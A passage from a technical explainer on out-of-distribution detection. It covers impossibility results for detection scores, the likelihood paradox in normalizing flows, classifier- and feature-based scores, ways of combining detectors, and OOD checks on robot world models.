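3. In what remains of R*, q is more than c times p. In what remains of R, q is at most c times p.
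4. R* therefore has at least as much probability under Q as R does.

If many inputs share the same ratio, reaching α exactly may require rejecting some of them at random.

For the brighter signs in the example, the likelihood ratio rises with x₁, so the best score is x₁ itself. Its threshold is 1.64 and its β is 91%, compared with 85% for |x₁|. But if the signs are darker instead, with a mean of −3, x₁ rejects fewer than one in 500,000 of them, while |x₁| still rejects 85%.

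The lemma also shows when a shift is hard to detect. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the likelihood ratio is highest at average brightness, so the best detector rejects the signs closest to the average. It rejects only about 10% of inputs from Q. Because q is at most twice p, no detector can exceed the limit Mα = 10%. The same detector rejects 0.06% of the brighter signs. At 95% recall, no choice of score lets one detector reject both 85% of the brighter signs and 10% of inputs from Q.

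Using the lemma requires knowing Q. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) gives the lemma's test as the optimum for OOD detection and notes that neither density is known, although benchmarks supply samples from both. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (Zhang and Wischik, 2022) argues that many existing methods amount to a likelihood ratio with a stand-in for Q. If the stand-in is uniform, for example, the ratio is highest where p is lowest, so the detector rejects low-density inputs.

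Choosing a score implicitly chooses a Q, even if the developer never names one. Any positive score s(x) with a finite average under P is, up to a constant factor, the likelihood ratio for the Q whose density is proportional to s(x)p(x). For the brightness score, this Q is ordinary traffic reweighted by |x₁|, so that unusually bright and dark signs are more common. The brightness score is therefore the best detector for that shift, whether or not anyone expects the shift to happen.

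### Blind spots of every score

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath prove that the gap in the worked example is unavoidable. Their Proposition 1 applies to any score computed from a single input, even one that uses exact knowledge of P. It assumes only that, for some set of scores with positive probability under P, the score does not uniquely determine the input. Some Q different from P then has β = α at every threshold, and therefore an AUROC of 0.5.

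The proof constructs Q by changing how often inputs with the same score occur relative to each other. For example, among inputs with a score of 1, it picks a group that has some but not all of the probability, then makes that group rarer and the others more common, keeping the total probability of a score of 1 the same. Doing this for every score in the set changes the distribution of inputs but not the distribution of scores. In the worked example, moving x₂ has the same effect.

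The condition is easy to meet for images. A score stored as a 32-bit number can take at most about 4.3 billion values, while the number of possible 32-by-32-pixel colour images has more than 7,000 digits, so many images must share a score. The condition fails if, for example, the input is a single number and the score is that number.

Collecting more inputs does not help if the detector keeps only their scores, because a thousand independent draws from this Q have the same distribution of scores as a thousand independent draws from P.

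A simpler construction makes β zero at the threshold in use and needs no condition on the score. Let Q be P restricted to the accepted region, which here means German signs as they ordinarily occur, minus the 5% that the detector rejects. The detector then accepts every input from Q. The total variation distance between P and Q is only 5%, and the AUROC is 0.475, slightly worse than chance.

Proposition 2 of the same paper concerns perfect detection. It states that if Q has positive probability on the support of P, roughly the region where inputs from P can occur, then every detector has a nonzero probability of error. The total variation limit gives a quantitative version. Rearranging it shows that the two error rates satisfy

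α + (1 − β) ≥ 1 − TV,

so both can be zero only if TV is 1. For the brighter signs TV is 87%, and the error rates of any detector add up to at least 13%.

As worded, the proposition is slightly too strong. In one of the paper's examples, Q is produced by moving every input from P to the diagonal line x₁ = x₂ while preserving the input's distance from the average. This line lies inside the support of P, but an input from P has zero probability of falling on it, so a detector that rejects only inputs on the line makes no errors. The proposition holds if overlap means a region where both distributions have positive density with respect to a common measure. Adding a little measurement noise to the points on the line would create such an overlap.

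### Whether a blind spot matters

These results prove that blind spots exist, but not that one will occur when a detector is in use. Ordinary traffic with its strangest 5% removed is a blind spot at the chosen threshold, but a detector doesn't need to reject it. Random pairings of brightness and pictogram might be just as harmless.

Other blind spots are dangerous. The German-trained classifier in Maletzky and colleagues' experiment mislabelled 1.15% of German test images. Suppose a detector accepts some of those mislabelled images, and let Q contain only the accepted ones. Then β and the classifier's accuracy are both zero. This Q is contrived, but images from a stretch of road where the causes of those errors are common would resemble it more than the calibration data do.

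There is also evidence from real data that scores gain on one shift at the expense of another. *No True State-of-the-Art?* (Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) compared several well-known methods on 16 pairs of ID and OOD datasets and found that none was inherently better than the others. On simple artificial datasets, the best method depended on the structure of the ID and OOD data. The propositions explain why a method that does best on one pair need not do best on another, but they do not predict which method will do best on a given pair.

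Whether a miss is harmful also depends on the model that the detector protects. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) simulated a perfect detector by using the true ID and OOD labels of 27 OOD datasets. The classifier still made errors on inputs that this detector accepted. For some kinds of OOD data, it also classified a considerable share of the rejected inputs correctly. Failing to reject only those correctly classified inputs would do no harm.

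The likelihood ratio reflects none of this, because it depends on where an input came from and not on whether the model handles it correctly. Paplhám and colleagues compared fourteen uncertainty methods on datasets in which many people had labelled each image. They ranked the methods once by how well each detected OOD inputs and once by how well each identified the classifier's avoidable errors, and the two rankings differed substantially. β by itself is therefore not an adequate measure of success for a designer who mainly wants to prevent wrong labels.

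### Learning a detector from ID data alone

So far the score has been fixed, and Q has been chosen to defeat it. A training method might seem more promising, since it can adapt the score to the ID data. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines when this works.

They consider a set of possible pairs of P and Q, and a training method that selects a detector from a given class using n ID inputs and no OOD inputs. The detector's error combines mistakes on both kinds of input, weighted by π, the share of inputs in use that are OOD. The method is not given π. OOD detection is "learnable" if the method's expected error approaches the lowest error in the class as n grows, at a rate that applies to every pair in the set. A parallel definition uses AUROC instead of error.

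Their impossibility theorems state that OOD detection is not learnable under the following assumptions.

| Pairs of P and Q | Measure | Assumptions about the class |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | Error | At least two detectors disagree about whether some input is OOD |
| All pairs | AUROC | Two scores rank some pair of inputs in opposite orders |
| All pairs without overlap | Error | For every input, some detector rejects it; the VC dimension is finite; there is no limit on how many inputs a detector can accept |
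| All pairs without overlap | AUROC | For every input, some score ranks it as the most unusual of all; the VC dimension d is finite; there are at least (28d + 14) log(14d + 7) possible inputs |
| Any set with an overlapping pair, at every OOD share π | Error | Fully connected neural networks or common classifier scores, with a single ID class |

The VC dimension of a class is the largest number of inputs that the class can divide into two groups in every possible way. In ordinary classification, a finite VC dimension is enough for learning. Neural networks of a fixed size generally have a finite VC dimension, so the theorems for pairs without overlap apply to realistic models.

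Two inputs a and b that both occur under P are enough to explain the AUROC result for all pairs. The best score ranks a as more unusual than b if every OOD input is a copy of a, and ranks b as more unusual if every OOD input is a copy of b. The ID data are identical in both cases, so a training method can't use them to determine which ranking is best.

The theorem in the last row applies even if the set contains a single P and a single Q, as long as π can vary. When P and Q overlap, the best detector accepts inputs in the overlap if OOD inputs are rare and rejects them if OOD inputs are common, so no detector is best for every π. A designer who fixes recall at 95% has already settled this trade-off, and if Q is known, the best detector follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma. The more relevant obstacle for that designer is that Q is unknown. The AUROC theorems address this obstacle, since AUROC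 does not depend on π.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthen the result for distributions without overlap. They show that learning is still impossible when any detector is allowed and the number of training inputs can depend on the pair of in-distribution and OOD distributions, instead of following one rate for every pair. For every training method, there are pairs on which the expected error is at least π(1 − π), or arbitrarily close to it, where π is the fraction of inputs that are OOD. If 10% of inputs are OOD, this bound is 9%, while a detector that accepts everything has an error of 10%.

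Their proof uses detectors that each accept every number between 0 and 1 except one. Suppose P covers all the numbers but one, and every OOD input is the missing number. The detector that rejects only that number would be perfect. But a finite sample of ID inputs leaves infinitely many numbers unseen, and the sample doesn't show which of them is missing from P. This class has a VC dimension of 1, so the example also disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that a finite VC dimension is sufficient whenever the class contains a perfect detector.

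In two or more dimensions, it is also not enough to assume that ID inputs fill a convex region, one without dents or holes. Garov and Chaudhuri describe a P with almost all its probability on the edge of a disc. A cautious detector accepts only the polygon whose corners are the outermost training inputs, because convexity guarantees that everything inside it is ID. But a new input from the edge almost always falls just outside the polygon, however many corners it has, so the detector rejects almost all ID inputs. Calibration could restore recall by adding a margin around the polygon, but without a further assumption, Q could lie in that margin.

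All these theorems describe the worst pair in a set. Fang and colleagues observe that their conditions may fail in practice, and both papers prove that learning becomes possible under extra assumptions, such as a known minimum distance between ID and OOD inputs. Fang and colleagues also show that fully connected networks can learn to detect non-overlapping OOD inputs if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite, which is true of 32-by-32 colour images. This result is of limited help because, with a single ID class, the class of detectors must include almost every way of dividing those images into ID and OOD, and a training set contains only a minute fraction of the images.

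## Choosing a score and knowing what it cannot see

Every score misses some shifts, so choosing a score means deciding which misses to accept. Most detectors use likelihood under a generative model, a classifier's confidence, distance between learned features, or disagreement within an ensemble. The table gives standard formulas, with signs chosen so that a higher score means a more unusual input.

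| Score | Formula for s(x) | What a high score means | A shift it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | −log p(x) | The model gives the input a low density | House numbers, for a model of animal and vehicle photographs |
| Classifier confidence | 1 − the largest label probability | The classifier is unsure which known label applies | Dogs that the classifier confidently labels as trucks |
| Mahalanobis distance | The smallest value over classes c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c) | The features are far from every class average | Dogs whose features resemble those of cats |
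| Nearest neighbour | 1 − the largest cosine similarity between h and a stored h_i | No stored training input has similar features | New objects whose features match a stored input |
| Ensemble disagreement | H(p̄) − the average of H(p_m) | The models give conflicting labels | New objects to which every model gives the same label |

The feature vector h is the list of numbers that a classifier computes from an input just before it computes label probabilities. The average feature vector of class c is μ_c, and Σ describes how features vary around these averages. The entropy H is highest when the probabilities are spread evenly. Model m in the ensemble gives label probabilities p_m, and p̄ is the average of p_m over all the models.

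### Likelihood under a generative model

A generative model learns the distribution of its training data, and some of these models can calculate a density p(x) for any input. Since the 1990s, researchers have proposed detecting OOD inputs by rejecting those with low density. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found that this method failed for a model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested on photographs of house numbers.

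The model, Glow, is a normalizing flow, a network that reversibly converts an image into numbers resembling random noise. It gave the house numbers a higher likelihood than the CIFAR-10 photographs. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and house numbers 2.389, where a lower figure means a higher likelihood. Each image has 3,072 pixel values, so the difference is about 3,300 bits per image, or a density ratio of about 2 to the power of 3,300.

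The same thing happened with two other types of generative model, and with a flow trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits. Averaging the likelihoods of five flows made almost no difference. The effect was not symmetric, since a flow trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher likelihood than house numbers.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, measured an AUROC of 5.5% for Glow on this pair of datasets. No threshold is useful at that AUROC. The ROC curve never falls as the detector rejects more ID inputs, and β is the curve's height at 95% recall, so the area under the curve is at least 0.95β. β is therefore at most 5.8%.

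Reversing the score would raise the AUROC to 94.5%, but the reversed score would fail on other datasets. For a flow trained on celebrity faces, the ordinary score has an AUROC of 6.4% on house numbers and 69.1% on CIFAR-10. Reversing the score changes these to 93.6% and 30.9%.

### Explanations for the house-number result

The first explanation concerned variance. The two datasets have similar average pixel values, but house numbers vary less around them. If the averages are equal, a second-order approximation to the difference in average log-likelihood is

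E_Q[log p(x)] − E_P[log p(x)] ≈ ½ × trace[C × (Σ_Q − Σ_P)],

where C is the curvature of log p and the other two matrices are the covariances of the pixel values. Where log p curves downwards, as it does at the peak of a normal distribution, a dataset with less variance gets a higher likelihood. The brightness score in the earlier example missed signs with a narrower range of brightness for the same reason.

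For a simplified flow that stretches all parts of the input space equally, Nalisnick and colleagues reduced the right-hand side to

(12.3a₁² + 6.5a₂² + 14.5a₃²) / 2σ².

The three numbers are the differences in variance between CIFAR-10 and the house-number images, one for each colour channel. The trained weights determine the a terms, and σ² is the variance of the flow's noise. The result cannot be negative, whatever the weights, which is consistent with the failure of the five-model average. Moving an image's pixel values towards grey, which reduces their variance, increased its likelihood, as the analysis predicted.

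This explains the direction of the effect but leaves open whether the true distribution of CIFAR-10 images would also give house numbers a high density. In a follow-up paper, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) argued that an input can have high density without being typical.

Suppose an image has 3,072 independent pixel values, each standard normal. The density is highest when every value is zero, which is a plain grey image. But the squared values of a random image add up to about 3,072, and 95% of images have a sum within about 154 of that number. A plain grey image has a sum of zero, so random sampling would practically never produce one. Most of the probability lies in a thin shell far from the point of highest density.

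Now reduce every standard deviation by 10%. The sum of squares falls to about 2,490, and a detector that rejects only low densities accepts essentially all of these images. Nalisnick and colleagues' typicality test instead uses the score

s(x) = |−log p(x) − average of −log p over the training data|.

This test also rejects densities that are too high, so in the example it rejects essentially all the shrunken images. In experiments, it detected the out-of-distribution data in several of the dataset pairs where plain likelihood had failed. The paper also notes that the flow never generates images resembling house numbers, despite giving them high density, as the typical-set explanation predicts.

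The typicality test can also miss anomalous inputs. An image in which every value is 1 has a sum of squares of 3,072, so the test gives it the lowest possible score, even though its average pixel value is 55 standard deviations from what random images would have. Li and colleagues use a similar example to argue that typicality depends on which property of the input one measures. Nalisnick and colleagues report that detection varied drastically between types of generative model on the same pair of datasets.

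Zhang and colleagues attribute the result to estimation error instead. They argue that nobody would expect to draw a house number from the true CIFAR-10 distribution, even with infinitely many samples. If so, the true density for such images is zero and the model's estimate is wrong. They acknowledge that nobody can test this assumption.

An obvious objection is that a model with such large errors should also generate house numbers. Zhang and colleagues answer it with a counting argument. Suppose P contains a million equally likely images and Q contains 10,000 others. A model moves 1% of its probability from P to Q:

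- Each image in P now has a probability of 0.99 in a million.
- Each image in Q has a probability of 1 in a million.

Every OOD image is now more probable than any ID image, yet 99% of the images the model generates still come from P. The average log-likelihood of ID images falls by only 0.01. If Q contained only 100 images, moving 0.01% of the probability to Q would be enough. House numbers may resemble this small Q because there are far fewer smooth images than textured ones.

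Zhang and colleagues also object that the typical set is an arbitrary choice. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 flips is all heads, but the typical set contains only sequences with about 75 heads. Replacing one of those sequences with the all-heads sequence gives a set of the same size and slightly higher total probability. The typical set's high total probability and small size therefore cannot justify treating the all-heads sequence as OOD.

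The typicality test's success does not settle the disagreement. If a model mistakenly gives OOD inputs very high densities, a test that rejects very high densities will catch them whatever the true distribution looks like. Stronger evidence for estimation error comes from experiments that train a model to lower the likelihood of a particular OOD dataset. Zhang and colleagues found that a model could do this while keeping a high likelihood on ID data, so the failure is not inevitable for that type of model.

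Kirichenko and colleagues explain why flows make this kind of error. Each layer of the flows they studied changes some pixels using a prediction from the others. In simplified form, the new value is

(pixel value − predicted value) × e^a,

where the network chooses a. Larger values of a increase the likelihood, but they also magnify prediction errors, which reduce it. The likelihood is therefore high when the network predicts pixels accurately. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, so a network can learn to predict them without learning what the picture shows. This works especially well on house numbers because they contain large patches of a single colour.

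Three experiments support this account. A flow trained only on clothing images accurately predicted the hidden pixels of handwritten digits. Restricting the prediction network so that it could not easily copy neighbouring pixels made the flow assign digits lower likelihood than clothing, although a similar change did not fully solve the problem for celebrity faces and house numbers. Giving the flow features from an image classifier instead of pixels raised the AUROC on CIFAR-10 and house numbers from about 6% to 73%. The feature vectors had 1,792 dimensions, so high dimensionality alone cannot explain the original failure.

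Estimation error and pixel correlations are compatible explanations, but estimation error and the typical-set view make conflicting claims about the true density. A further explanation, from Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, is that very high densities occur around simple data that can vary in only a few directions. Such a region can have a high density but contain almost no probability. They therefore combine likelihood with an estimate of the number of directions. *Resultant* (2024) describes the failure as unresolved, and Kim (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, proposes disturbing inputs more strongly the less they resemble stored ID data.

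A better density model would not necessarily solve the detection problem either. Li and colleagues give an example in which P is normal with mean 0 and Q is normal with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The exact density of P ranks inputs by their distance from zero, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. A badly wrong model centred far to the left of zero ranks them by x, which gives an AUROC of 0.92, the best possible.

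Density also depends on the scale of measurement. If light intensity follows an exponential distribution, its density is highest at zero. On a logarithmic scale, the same distribution has its highest density at the average intensity and almost none near zero intensity. A change of scale can therefore reverse which images count as unusual. Zhang and colleagues reply that a change of scale cannot give positive density to inputs that had zero density, so the objection matters less if P and Q do not overlap.

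### Classifier confidence

Many systems already have a classifier, and a developer can use its label probabilities without training another model. The confidence score from the opening example is the simplest option. Other versions use the entropy of the label probabilities, or the raw class values that the classifier converts into probabilities. All of them measure how strongly the classifier favours particular labels.

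A classifier's confidence does not measure whether an input is familiar. Li and colleagues trained a small classifier on automobiles and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its confidence on the dogs was almost the same as on trucks. A confidence threshold that rejects most of the dogs would therefore also reject most of the trucks.

Ambiguous ID inputs cause the reverse problem. Many photographs in the 1,000-class ImageNet dataset show several objects, so more than one label is reasonable. When Li and colleagues compared only these ID images with the OOD images in the ImageNet-OOD test set, the AUROC was just about 0.6.

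Ambiguous inputs also affect calibration. Suppose 6% of German road signs are so dirty that their top label gets less than 50% probability. In a large calibration set, more than 5% of the scores will probably exceed 0.5, and so will the threshold for 95% recall. The detector then accepts the required share of German signs, but it also accepts every foreign sign whose top label gets more than 50% probability.

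Li and colleagues tested 14 image classifiers trained or adapted for ImageNet on three OOD datasets: ImageNet-OOD, surface textures, and photographs of plants and animals. At 95% recall, the confidence score accepted an average of 66.5% of OOD inputs, so β averaged 33.5%. The entropy and raw-value scores also accepted more than 60% on average. On photographs of striped textures, all these scores performed close to chance.

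The problem also occurs with text. In the same paper, a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another was 96.3% accurate on ID sentence pairs. When the OOD pairs used sentences from image captions, the detector accepted at least 95% of them at 95% recall, which is no better than a random score.

### Distance in feature space

A classifier's features contain more information than its label probabilities. The Mahalanobis score measures the distance from an input's features to the nearest class average, giving less weight to directions in which in-distribution features vary widely. It can reject an input with unusual features even when the classifier labels that input confidently.

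The method still depends on what the features retain. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on only the airplane, cat and truck classes of CIFAR-10. It reached 95% accuracy, but its training did not require it to distinguish cats from dogs. Dog features overlapped almost entirely with cat features, and the Mahalanobis score separated dogs from ID images with an AUROC of only 0.537. If both groups' scores were normally distributed with equal spread, this AUROC would give a β of about 6.5% at 95% recall.

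Nearest-neighbour scores compare an input with individual training inputs instead of class averages. They suit classes that form several separate clusters, since the average of such a class may lie in an empty region between the clusters. But they cannot recover information that the features have lost. They are also sensitive to contamination, because one OOD image among the stored training inputs can make the detector accept others like it.

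#### The oracle experiment

Li and colleagues tried to separate two causes of failure. The features might not distinguish ID from OOD inputs, or they might do so in a way the score does not capture. They tested four classifiers trained on ImageNet on the three OOD datasets described above.

For each classifier and OOD dataset, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle" to separate ID features from OOD features and tested it on held-out examples of both. An ordinary detector cannot be trained this way because it has no examples from the relevant Q. Even the oracle could not clearly separate the harder OOD datasets from the ID data. Li and colleagues call the remaining error, one minus the oracle's AUROC, irreducible.

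That term is somewhat too strong, because the oracle was a linear classifier, which added up the features with fixed weights. A curved boundary might separate the same features better, so the oracle's error is only an estimate of the limit for other detectors. The experiment is still informative, because an ordinary detector has to work without the OOD examples that the oracle received.

They then measured how much the choice of features mattered. They used ID and OOD data together to find the main directions in which the features varied, and kept the 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions that gave the Mahalanobis score its highest AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two classifiers built on vision transformers, it removed nearly all the error that the oracle had shown to be avoidable.

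Irrelevant features make a shift harder to detect because their random variation hides it. Suppose all features are independent and standard normal, and a shift moves the average of one feature by 3. At 95% recall, using distance from the average as the score gives a β of 85% if that is the only feature, just under 50% with ten features, and about 16% with 100.

The best features depended on the OOD dataset. For one of the transformers, keeping the 32 best directions for ImageNet-OOD improved detection on that dataset but made it significantly worse on textures and on the plant and animal photographs. A developer with only ID data cannot tell which features to discard. Using examples of expected OOD inputs to choose which to discard would make the detector more specialised to those examples.

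### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble is a set of models trained on the same task, for instance from different random starting points. Its disagreement score is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. The subtraction removes uncertainty that all the models share.

Suppose two models choose between two labels. If both give each label 50%, the average prediction and each individual prediction have an entropy of 1 bit, so disagreement is zero. If one model gives the labels 90% and 10% while the other gives 10% and 90%, the average is still 50% for each label, with an entropy of 1 bit, but each individual prediction has only 0.47 bits, so disagreement is 0.53 bits. The disagreement score can therefore distinguish an ambiguous input from one on which the models conflict.

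The score misses any OOD input on which the models make the same mistake. If every model labels a dog as a truck with 99% probability, disagreement is zero and the detector accepts the dog at every threshold. Such shared mistakes are plausible when the models have the same architecture and training data. A similar score for robots' predictive models measures their disagreement about what will happen next.

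Li and colleagues argue more generally that more ID data can make disagreement less useful. As data accumulate, the range of models that fit them narrows, so disagreement falls even though OOD inputs still exist. The researchers demonstrated this with a classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks that kept its features fixed and represented uncertainty only in its final layer. With more training data, the uncertainty shrank and detection worsened, approaching that of a single model.

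The argument is strongest for models like this one, in which enough data determine a single set of weights. Large neural networks may behave identically on ID data but differently elsewhere, so an ensemble of them could still disagree about OOD inputs even with unlimited ID data, although nothing in the training requires it. The experiment shows that disagreement can disappear, but it doesn't establish that this must happen in every ensemble.

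### Outlier exposure, scale and different training

The classifier-based scores share a weakness, which is that the training task rewards only features that separate the known labels. Outlier exposure changes the task by adding OOD examples during training. The model minimises

classification error on ID data + w × error against equal label probabilities on outliers,

where w controls how much the outliers matter. The model thus learns to be unsure about them.

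Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier this way with w = 0.5. Detection improved on most datasets containing new kinds of object but not on handwritten digits, which probably differ too much from the outlier photographs. The classifier also became less accurate on ID data, and its accuracy fell by more than 10% on covariate-shifted versions of familiar objects. A designer who wants a classifier to keep working in rain or with a new camera might not accept that loss of accuracy.

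Another option is to add a class for "anything else". In one experiment, the known classes were keyboards and porcupines, and the extra class contained cups and skyscrapers. The model recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but it did poorly on hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than cups.

Larger models and more varied training data help more consistently. But Li and colleagues found that the oracle still had more than 5% error on ImageNet-OOD even with the largest model they tested, which was trained on internet-scale data, and the best ordinary detector did worse. Some of the apparent progress also came from exposure to the OOD classes, because several of the best models had been trained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that ImageNet-OOD's images come from.

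Li and colleagues conclude that it is fundamentally mistaken to use classifiers trained only on ID data to detect new kinds of object. Their experiments support the narrower practical point that a developer cannot assume a classifier has retained the information needed to recognize them. The experiments do not show that every such detector is useless, and a different training task can preserve much more of that information.

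*Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (Reehorst and Schniter, 2025) provides evidence for this by comparing ordinary classifiers with SupCSI, a contrastive training method. SupCSI trains a network to give similar features to altered copies of the same image or to images of the same class, and different features to other images. The network also learns to recognise image rotations, which encourages it to retain details that ordinary labelling doesn't need.

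The detectors had these OOD rejection rates with CIFAR-10 as the ID data and 95% recall on the test images. CIFAR-100 is a similar collection with 100 other classes.

| Detector | House numbers | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 11.7% | 21.2% |
| Classifier confidence | 74.9% | 32.6% |
| SupCSI | 91.9% | 59.8% |

Neither of the two simpler scores is always better than the other. When house numbers were the ID data, Mahalanobis distance rejected an average of 67.6% of OOD inputs across four datasets, compared with 61.4% for classifier confidence. SupCSI did better than both in each setting, but it still accepted about 40% of the CIFAR-100 images in the table.

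### Combining detectors

Different scores miss different shifts, so a developer may want to use several. The simplest rule accepts an input only if every detector accepts it, but false rejections then accumulate. If three detectors each reject at most 5% of ID inputs, together they may reject as many as 15%, so the combination guarantees only 85% recall.

The actual recall depends on how much the rejections overlap. If each of the three detectors rejects exactly 5% of in-distribution inputs, recall is 95% when they all reject the same inputs, 85.7% when their decisions are independent, and 85% when no two reject the same input. Calibrating each detector separately does not measure this overlap.

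*Conformalized Tree-Based Gradient Ensembles for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Plausible Recourse* (Ali, 2026) uses this rule with three detectors, each calibrated at 5%, to screen advice for people who receive an unfavourable automated decision. Ali states that the calibration does not guarantee joint coverage. The detectors individually rejected 7.1%, 4.4% and 6.4% of real records with favourable outcomes, so between 82.1% and 92.9% of those records must have passed all three.

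#### Dividing the false-rejection rate

To guarantee 95% recall for the combination, the developer can choose separate rates that add up to 5%:

α₁ + α₂ + α₃ = 5%.

The probability that at least one detector rejects an ID input is at most the sum of the separate rejection probabilities, however the detectors depend on each other. If a 5% limit is divided equally among three detectors, each has a limit of 1.67% and needs at least 59 calibration inputs for a finite threshold. All three can use the same calibration inputs if the scores and the division are fixed beforehand.

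The division can be unequal. In the earlier example with two independent features, one detector could check brightness and the other the pictogram. The table shows β when one feature's average shifts by 3.

| Rate for brightness | Rate for pictogram | β for the brightness shift | β for the pictogram shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No detector | 85% | 5% |
| 4% | 1% | 83% | 68% |
| 2.5% | 2.5% | 78% | 78% |

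Giving the pictogram detector 1% lowers β for the brightness shift by 2 percentage points and raises β for the pictogram shift by 63 points. It can therefore be worthwhile to give a small share of α to a second detector that responds to a different kind of shift. The best division depends on which shifts the designer expects and how harmful a miss would be.

A redundant detector only raises the thresholds. If all three detectors use the same brightness score and each rejects 1.67% of ID inputs, they always reject the same inputs. The combination therefore also rejects only 1.67%, and β for the brightness shift falls from 85% to 73%.

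#### Calibrating one combined score

Calibrating the combination itself avoids this waste:

1. Use ID data outside the calibration set to convert each detector's score into a p-value, the share of ID inputs that score at least as high.
2. Combine the p-values into a single score with a fixed formula.
3. Calibrate that score on held-out ID inputs in the usual way.

The rank argument applies to any score, including the combined one, so recall is at least 95% however the original scores depend on each other. Converting to p-values puts scores with different units on a common scale. Errors in that conversion can reduce β but do not invalidate the recall guarantee. Reehorst and Schniter use a similar procedure, with a stricter threshold for developers who want assurance about their particular calibration set.

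The formula in the second step determines what the combination detects. Bonferroni's rule uses the smallest p-value, so one very unusual score is enough for a rejection. Fisher's rule uses −2 times the sum of the logarithms of the p-values, so several mildly unusual scores can also add up to a rejection.

For example, suppose three independent detectors give p-values of 0.06 each. With α = 5%, Bonferroni's rule accepts the input because no p-value is below 0.0167. Fisher's rule rejects it because its statistic is 16.9, above the threshold of 12.6. If the p-values are 0.01, 0.9 and 0.9, Bonferroni's rule rejects the input, but Fisher's statistic is only 9.6, so Fisher's rule accepts it. Bonferroni's rule suits shifts that affect only one score, and Fisher's suits shifts that affect several.

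Reehorst and Schniter tested these rules on 24 scores with CIFAR-10 as the ID data. At 95% recall, Fisher's rule rejected an average of 86.2% of inputs from four OOD datasets, and Bonferroni's rejected 79.2%. Their own rule, which adds up evidence from the unusual scores and gives little weight to the ordinary ones, also rejected 86.2%. SupCSI without the extra scores rejected 82.4%.

The average includes both gains and losses. With their rule, the 24 scores raised β from 91.9% to 99.3% on house numbers but lowered it from 59.8% to 54.3% on CIFAR-100. In another test, they removed one CIFAR-10 class at a time from training and treated it as OOD. At 75% recall, SupCSI rejected 79.5% of the removed class on average, while the combination of 24 scores rejected 75.2%. SupCSI's scores were by far the most informative in this test, and the weaker scores diluted them.

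A combination is still a single score computed from one input, so the impossibility propositions apply to it too. Combining helps only if at least one detector responds to the shift. If all three use the features of the classifier trained on airplanes, cats and trucks, none can recover the differences between cats and dogs that the classifier failed to learn.

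## Finding misses that begin in the model beneath the score: robot world models

Some detectors used on robots score a prediction instead of an observation. Before the robot acts, a learned model predicts the outcome of the action, and the detector checks whether the predicted outcome resembles the training data. If the prediction is wrong but still resembles that data, the detector accepts it. The error starts in the predicting model, so changing the detector's score or threshold may not fix it.

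### How a robot uses a world model

A latent world model has three learned parts. An encoder compresses recent camera images into a list of numbers called the latent state. A dynamics model predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. A decoder turns latent states back into images. In training, the dynamics model learns to match the latent state that the encoder computes from the next real image.

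The robot can then try out actions without moving. It feeds each predicted state back into the dynamics model to simulate several steps, then picks the actions with the best predicted result. This is useful for tasks that are hard to describe with equations, such as sliding a fried egg off a spatula, one of the tasks Seo and Bajcsy study.

A world model's predictions are reliable only near the states and actions in its training data. Robot data are scarce, and developers often leave out crashes because they are costly. A robot that searches for good predicted outcomes can also exploit the model's mistakes, since an action wrongly predicted to be safe looks as attractive as one that is safe. An OOD check is meant to remove such actions from the search. The detector takes a state and a proposed action as input. P is the distribution of state-action pairs in the recorded runs, and Q is the distribution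 of unfamiliar pairs that the robot considers.

### Familiar predictions for unfamiliar actions

Yu and colleagues found that this check can fail because the world model barely responds to the action. They simulated a car that moves at 1 metre per second and must avoid a disc with a radius of 0.4 metres. The world model's input is an overhead view of the car, and it is trained only on collision-free runs.

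These runs include many images of the car near the disc but little variety in steering there, because most other steering would have caused a crash. The data therefore contain little information about the effects of other steering near the disc. The trained model responded weakly to steering in that area and in outer areas with little data.

The real car responds to steering equally everywhere. Its steering rate ranges from −1.25 to 1.25 radians per second and each step lasts 0.05 seconds, so switching from full left to full right changes the heading after one step by 0.125 radians, or about 7 degrees. To compare this with the model's response, Yu and colleagues altered the recorded steering by increasing amounts and encoded the images that the true motion would produce. The model underestimated the effect of even small alterations, and it underestimated the effect of larger ones by more.

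They then tested three scores on these altered actions. The nearest-neighbour score was the average distance from the predicted state to the closest predicted states in the training data. Its average over the samples near the disc stayed below the threshold for 90% ID recall across the whole range of alterations. This shows that the typical score failed to respond to a large change in the action, but it does not give the value of β, because individual samples may have scored above the threshold.

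The ensemble score did somewhat better on average, but for some samples it fell as the steering moved further from the recorded value. Its ten networks had learned to imitate the world model's predictions, so they could all copy the same weak response.

The third score used flow matching, a method that learns to transform predicted states into random noise. States that end up far from the centre of the noise distribution get high scores. This score responded most to the altered steering, but the detector using it still accepted some dangerous actions, including one that would have led to a collision.

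Calibration cannot reveal this problem. The calibration runs contain the same kinds of action as the training runs, and the model predicts those accurately.

### The condition for a miss

Yu and colleagues prove when a weak response must cause a miss. Their Proposition 1 considers one state, one recorded action u* and another action at distance d from u*. It uses six quantities:

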